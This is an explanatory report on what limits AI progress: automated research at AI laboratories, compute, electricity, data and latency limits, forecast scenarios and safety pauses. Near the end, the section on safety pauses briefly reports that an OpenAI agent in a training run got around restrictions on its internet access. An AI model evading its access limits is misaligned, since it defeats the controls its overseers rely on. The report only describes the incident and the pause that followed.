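OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. That figure measures running time, and an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue, and high-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output.

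Anthropic rated Claude's role in its AI research and development on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached level 4 in 26% of this work by August, up from less than 1% in February, but had not reached level 5 in any of it. Anthropic based the measure on internal records such as Slack messages. Epoch AI describes its ratings on the scale as quite subjective, so the speed of the rise is more informative than the exact share.

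Staff estimates are less reliable. In a March 2026 poll, 130 Anthropic researchers estimated that they produced about four times their usual output, at the median, with Claude Mythos Preview, according to gentic.news. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the staff survey in it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

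Faster coding also speeds up a project by less than it speeds up the coding itself. Suppose coding takes 60% of the time and planning, checking and interpretation take the other 40%. If agents make coding ten times as fast, the project takes 46% of the original time, which makes it about 2.2 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic has already met this problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint.

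Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent. People made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for users who knew the subject better. This suggests that agents so far raise the value of skilled people, at least in coding.

### Independent tests of research ability

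Many tests of automated research have a score that an agent can check for itself, and agents do well on these. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that agents succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published results from the original code and data, and had saturated it fifteen months later.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested work without such a score. The research questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for chips to produce a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

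The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 overall and clearly rejected both. The agents proposed directions much like the human authors' but dismissed them after tests on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

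Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Both companies have since released stronger models. But the graders' complaints were basic. For instance, they said the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

Anthropic has reported better results on a narrower kind of judgement, choosing the next step in a research session. The best model's choice was better than a human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. This is compatible with the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found, because a model can choose good next steps in a project that a person has set up and still persist with a bad project of its own.

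### Migration and China's supply of researchers

The United States depends on migration for many of its researchers. In the last decade, students from abroad earned more than half of the AI-related master's degrees and nearly 60% of the PhDs at American universities, according to a fact sheet from NSPC Batten (2026). The fact sheet also cites a tracker which found that China educates more top AI researchers than any other country, but 72% of Chinese-educated AI researchers go on to work in American institutions.

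Tighter US visa rules could reduce the supply of AI researchers in the United States and increase it in China. The effect on frontier research would be slow if the rules mainly reduced student numbers, because a doctorate takes years, but faster if experienced researchers left. Returning researchers would help Chinese developers less while export controls limit the chips those developers can use.

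### From people to compute for experiments

Suppose a laboratory's researchers can each prepare ten experiments a month, and it has just enough chips to run them all. A year later, agents do most of the coding, and each researcher can prepare 30 experiments a month. If the laboratory then has 2.5 times as many chips, it can run at most 25 experiments per researcher each month, and fewer in practice because the agents use chips too. Its experiments were limited by researchers' time and are now limited by compute, even though it has more compute than before.

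Cunningham and colleagues list four separate possible bottlenecks: human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running agents and compute for training. Relieving one can make another the limit on progress. Adding agents may also bring diminishing returns because they duplicate each other's work, an effect that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes in its model of research.

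An episode at OpenAI suggests that its researchers could already use more chips than they have. In August 2026, the company restricted work on GPT-6 Astra for security reasons. Within a week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. OpenAI also mentions reports that researchers found other uses for the chips. A laboratory short of ideas or engineers would probably have left more of the chips idle. The substitute experiments may have been less valuable, though, so the episode doesn't show how much progress would speed up with more compute.

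In open-ended research, human judgement still seems to be a tighter limit than compute. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested left more than half of their model-use budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. More compute would have helped only if the agents had been able to use it productively.

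## How the binding input changes forecasts

A forecast of AI progress depends on which input its author expects to be the bottleneck. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that electricity, chips, data and latency would each allow by 2030. Latency is the delay built into each training step, however many chips a developer has. They concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible. That is 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4 and 400 times the estimate for Grok 4.

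### Four limits compared

| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest training run, 80% range (FLOP) | Midpoint (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one US campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 5 × 10^28 |
| Electricity across many US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^29 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 7 × 10^29 |
| Data, including images and video | 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 3 × 10^30 |
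| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 2 × 10^31 |

The midpoints are geometric means of the ranges. For chips, the published median is slightly higher, at 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

If a developer can spread a run over several data centres, electricity is the tightest limit, and the conclusion matches the midpoint for electricity in that case. It also matches the trend. The largest runs in 2024 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and fourfold growth each year for six years gives 2 × 10^29. The researchers therefore thought the trend could just about continue until 2030.

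"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" estimates the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 MW. The larger run needs 5,000 times as much compute. The estimate assumes that chips will become four times as energy-efficient, that lower-precision arithmetic will double that efficiency, and that runs will last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 GW.

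Sevilla and colleagues expected US data centre capacity to grow from 40 to 90 GW by 2030, with 30 GW used for AI and 60 GW for everything else. If the best-supplied company had a third of the AI capacity and used 80% of its share for one training run, that run would have 8 GW. This assumes that nobody builds more power stations than utilities and analysts were forecasting. They thought electricity would be the first limit on training, but that it would be easier to expand than chip production, because chips are made in a few highly specialised factories.

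The range for data is by far the widest. Its upper end could come from 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video. If that total doubled by 2030, filters removed 80% and developers made ten passes over the rest, they could train on 24 quadrillion tokens, counting repeats. With text alone and one pass, the indexed web would support a training run of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. The estimate depends heavily on whether images and video can replace text, which is still uncertain.

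The comparison leaves out skilled people. It also leaves open whether companies would pay hundreds of billions of dollars for the necessary cluster, so 2 × 10^29 is an estimate of what is technically possible.

### The latency limit

A model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer needs the result of the one before. Training must also finish one batch of text and adjust the parameters before starting the next. Extra chips can share the work within a layer or a batch, but each step still has to wait for the previous one to finish.

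Sevilla and colleagues estimated that one matrix multiplication, the basic calculation in a layer, takes at least 13.7 microseconds on eight linked chips. Starting the calculation takes 4.5 microseconds and sharing the results takes 9.2. Each layer needs four multiplications on the way forward and four on the way back, so it takes at least about 110 microseconds per batch.

They then assumed 120 microseconds per layer and batches of 60 million tokens, the size that GPT-4 reportedly reached. The largest model that could finish training in nine months would have 700 trillion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would train on 14 quadrillion tokens in 233 million batches. The time limit then implies about 850 layers:

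850 × 120 microseconds × 233 million ≈ 9 months.

This run would use 6 × 10^31 FLOP. In a real cluster, the results also have to travel between servers. With 300 million H100s, each layer would take about 400 microseconds per batch, and the limit would fall to 7 × 10^30 FLOP. Developers could raise this limit with larger batches, servers that link more chips, or more direct connections between servers. But beyond a certain size, larger batches do little to reduce the number of updates a model needs.

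Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts the latency limit at 2 × 10^31 FLOP but finds that moving data becomes a problem at 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a tenth the size of the training run that Sevilla and colleagues considered feasible. Much larger batches might solve this problem too, so their more optimistic conclusion depends partly on whether large batches work at that scale.

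### What has changed since 2024

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), commissioned by Google DeepMind, reached a similar conclusion. It predicted that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. It described compute as a tighter limit than data for general-purpose language models, because public text and other media could support several more years of growth and reasoning models use compute to generate much of their own training data. It still forecast that high-quality human text would become scarce.

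The same report gives a reason to doubt that the trend will last. Training compute was growing 4- to 5-fold a year, but Epoch AI expected the world's AI computing capacity to grow only 2.3-fold a year. The largest runs could outgrow the total because each used only about 2.5% of it. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, that share almost doubles annually. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that one run could use up to about 26% of the available chips, and at these rates the largest run would reach that share around early 2029. After that, the largest runs could grow only as fast as the total supply.

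The date of a 2 × 10^29 FLOP training run depends on when growth in training compute slows. Counting from Grok 4 in July 2025, the run would come in spring 2029 if compute grows fivefold a year and in late 2029 if it grows fourfold. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for chip sales, the run would come in early 2032.

The leading laboratories are still growing faster than the chip supply. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Each dollar also buys more computation every year, but much of that computation goes to serving customers.

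Other parts of the 2024 comparison have held up to varying degrees. Sevilla and colleagues expected packaging and memory to limit chip production and saw no shortage of logic wafers, but by late 2026 those were short too. They also excluded synthetic data, and developers can now use large amounts of compute on reinforcement learning, which needs little new text. Their electricity forecast assumed that training runs would keep getting longer. In its work on the power demands of frontier training, Epoch AI notes that if the length of runs is limited, developers could expand their hardware faster instead, which would require more power at once.

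Current sources name different bottlenecks, but they often mean different places, dates or activities.

| Source | Tightest limit | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 comparison | Electricity, then chips | One training run in 2030; electricity in the United States, chips worldwide |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | Compute, ahead of data | General-purpose language models, 2025–2030 |
| Pilz and colleagues | Electricity | The largest AI supercomputer in 2030 |
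| CSIS | Time to get electricity | New data centres in the United States |
| Epoch AI, 2026 findings | Chips for running models | Worldwide, 2026 |
| Stan | Data | China, 2026 |
| Depue | Records of how people work | Automating office work, up to 2030 |

Chips can be the tightest limit worldwide in 2026 even while electricity delays a data center campus in Virginia and a Chinese developer lacks good Chinese text. Forecasts disagree mainly about 2030. Those that rank electricity as the tightest limit were made in 2024 and early 2025, before the chip shortage spread to logic wafers.

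### Three forecasts from one starting point

Suppose a developer finishes a training run of 10^27 FLOP in January 2027, using 58 trillion tokens, the compute-optimal amount. One measure of the developer's progress is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year and reaches 1,000 times its starting level in August 2029. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress from threefold to tenfold a year. A rate above threefold would make most of the dates below earlier.

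| What happens from January 2027 | Yearly growth in effective compute | Date of a 1,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Recent trends continue | 13.5-fold | August 2029 |
| Text fixed, algorithms improve threefold | 12-fold, falling to 5-fold in the fourth year | Spring 2030 |
| Text fixed, algorithms improve 1.5-fold | 6-fold, falling below 2-fold | Late 2033 |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold, text ample | 7.5-fold | Mid-2030 |
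| Compute grows 1.5-fold and limits algorithms to the same rate | 2.25-fold | Mid-2035 |
| Compute fixed, research automated, strong feedback | over 100-fold | Mid-2028 |
| Compute fixed, research automated, feedback at its recent strength | High at first, then falling | About 2035 |
| Compute fixed, research automated, experiments irreplaceable | Soon close to none | Not in this century |

#### Text fixed, compute growing

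In this case, the developer never gets more than its 58 trillion tokens and spends all its extra compute on larger models. This limit is deliberately severe, since the estimated effective stock is about five times as large. Under the corrected loss formula, the first 4.5-fold increase in compute reduces loss as much as a 4-fold increase would with unlimited text. After four years, a 410-fold increase reduces loss only as much as a 36-fold increase would with unlimited text, and no amount of compute would match more than about a 75-fold increase.

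A 1,000-fold increase arrives only about eight months late if algorithms keep improving threefold a year. If extra parameters lose their value as quickly as Muennighoff and colleagues first estimated, the date moves to late 2031.

The delay is much longer if most algorithmic progress came from better data, because the shortage of text then slows algorithmic progress too. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who holds this view. They also cite a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and colleagues argue that most progress has had the same effect as adding data, which would mean that new methods can make up for missing text. The third row of the table illustrates Millidge's view, with algorithmic improvement at 1.5-fold a year. Even its date of late 2033 is optimistic, because it assumes seven years of 4.5-fold growth in compute, far beyond the scale that Sevilla and colleagues thought possible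 by 2030.

#### Text ample, compute slowing

If training compute grows only as fast as recent chip sales, the 1,000-fold increase comes about ten months later than on trend. This is nearly the same delay as with fixed text and steady algorithmic progress.

Here too, algorithmic progress may depend on the input that slows. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some new methods may save compute only in very large models. In the extreme case, the available compute limits how much algorithmic progress is usable. If chip budgets stopped growing and compute rose 1.5-fold a year through cheaper chips alone, usable algorithmic progress would also be 1.5-fold a year, and the date would move to 2035.

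#### Compute fixed, research automated

Suppose compute stops growing in January 2027, but AI agents raise research effort tenfold. By the substitution formula used earlier, research input rises 4.3-fold if σ is 2, but at most doubles if σ is 0.5, however much research effort increases.

The result also depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research input and algorithmic efficiency each grew about threefold a year. In the simplest model that fits this, one unit of research input, the starting amount, raises efficiency each year by 1.1 times its starting level. Past growth was exponential only because research input kept tripling. If it doubles once and then stays there, efficiency after ten years is

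1 + 10 × 1.1 × 2 = 23 times its starting level.

With σ at 2, improved models can keep adding to research input, so whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how strong that feedback is. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points. By their calculation, progress would keep accelerating without more compute if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%.

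Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that, for recent models, each additional point in a model's score raises researchers' productivity by 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure probably overstates the gain.

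At 9%, a 1% improvement in efficiency leads to another 0.6%, then 0.3%, and so on, totaling about 2.4%. At 15%, every improvement leads to another of the same size. The 1,000-fold increase takes about a year and a half with the stronger feedback and eight years with the weaker. Cunningham and colleagues believe the feedback is getting stronger, so this scenario has the widest range of dates.

### What published forecasts assume

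Cunningham and colleagues don't predict a date. Two of them wrote in a 2026 note for METR that the evidence for bottlenecks in data or compute was not overwhelming, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The acceleration could be short, however, if AI speeds up only part of the research. Suppose agents can improve a process that accounts for half the cost of training, but not the process behind the other half. Even if they eliminated the first half, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples. If most of the remaining improvements are beyond the agents' reach, a burst of progress could end without any shortage of chips or text.

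Forecasters in a 2025 METR study considered a large acceleration possible but unlikely. The median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding forecasting record, gave 8%, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was more confident in May 2026, giving a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. That would require agents to replace researchers' judgement as well as their coding, since people still set priorities in today's laboratories.

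*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, AI Futures Project, 2026) puts the doubling time for the length of task that AI systems can complete at 4 to 4.5 months. Extending such a trend assumes that the combined growth of its inputs continues, even if the forecast never mentions chips or data. If task length depends on effective compute, the time it takes for tasks to become ten times longer differs widely across the three compute scenarios. It is 13 months on trend, with a four-month doubling time, 17 months if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and three and a half years if compute and algorithms each grow only 1.5-fold a year.

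Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series on AI and compute, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. His forecast differs from a simple trend extrapolation mainly in how much further compute can drive progress, so a large new supply of text would do little to settle the disagreement.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives much later dates. In its June 2026 report, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047. To meet the report's definition, an AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

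These dates alone don't show what the panel expects for chips or electricity. They depend at least as much on the word "every" in the definition, because the slowest occupation determines the date. If Depue is right that fields such as accounting lack good training data, AI could automate much of its own development years before it met this definition. Cunningham and colleagues describe the same possibility, with rapid gains in research tasks that are easy to check and slower gains elsewhere. The late dates are therefore compatible with fast progress in AI research, and the gap between the two depends on how well skills transfer to fields with little data.

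### The record of data-wall forecasts

The idea of a "data wall" combines several predictions that have fared differently.

| Prediction | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| High-quality text runs out by 2024 (Villalobos and colleagues, 2022) | Developers found useful text outside the categories counted in the forecast |
| Pretraining on one internet cannot keep scaling as before (Sutskever, 2024) | Still open; developers gained much of their recent progress from other training |
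| All usable public text runs out around 2028 (Villalobos and colleagues, 2024) | The date has not arrived |
| Lack of text stops overall progress by the mid-2020s (a common reading of the first two) | Wrong |

Progress continued through 2025 and 2026. The 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 would take about a 12-fold increase in effective compute at the rate Cunningham and colleagues use. OpenAI's models also improved for 18 months without a new pretrained model, which is hard to reconcile with the view that progress depends on ever more text.

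This doesn't show that text was plentiful. Progress might have been faster with more of it, as Forethought argues, and nobody can observe what the same developers would have achieved with twice as much. The gains were also easiest to measure in subjects with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning works best, and they are weaker evidence about fields that depend on scarce records or expert judgement.

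Progress so far does not count against the 2028 forecast, which predicted continued growth until then and growth at a falling rate afterwards. The optimistic forecasts also predicted continued progress, so results from 2025 and 2026 do little to show which view is right. A better test would compare two models trained with the same compute and methods, one of them on much more good human text. If the difference between the models grew with scale, the case for a data wall would be much stronger, even if overall progress had not slowed.

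If a shortage of text does not visibly slow progress in one year, that is also only weak evidence that it won't in the next. Under the loss formula, extra compute loses value gradually when the amount of text is fixed. In the first year of the fixed-text scenario, the developer loses only about a tenth of its growth in effective compute, and new training methods could easily hide that loss.

### Safety pauses

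Developers can also pause training even when they have every input they need. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August on models it planned to release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer.

OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would pause other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press.

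These pauses were not bottlenecks in the sense used for inputs, because more chips or text would not have ended them sooner. More security researchers might have helped, but the company also had to decide how much risk to accept. The pauses did not necessarily leave chips idle, since OpenAI moved most of the capacity freed by its August restrictions to other models.

Short pauses hardly change a long-term forecast. With effective compute growing 13.5-fold a year, a two-week pause leaves a developer with about 10% less effective compute on a given date than it would have had. If growth then resumes at the old rate, every later milestone comes two weeks later. An open-ended pause is much harder to include in a forecast, because its length depends on incidents, safeguards and political decisions.

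Political resistance can also reduce the supply of an input. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A compute forecast can include these cancellations as slower growth in capacity, but it needs a separate assumption for the chance that a developer or government stops a training run when the data centre, chips and data are all ready.
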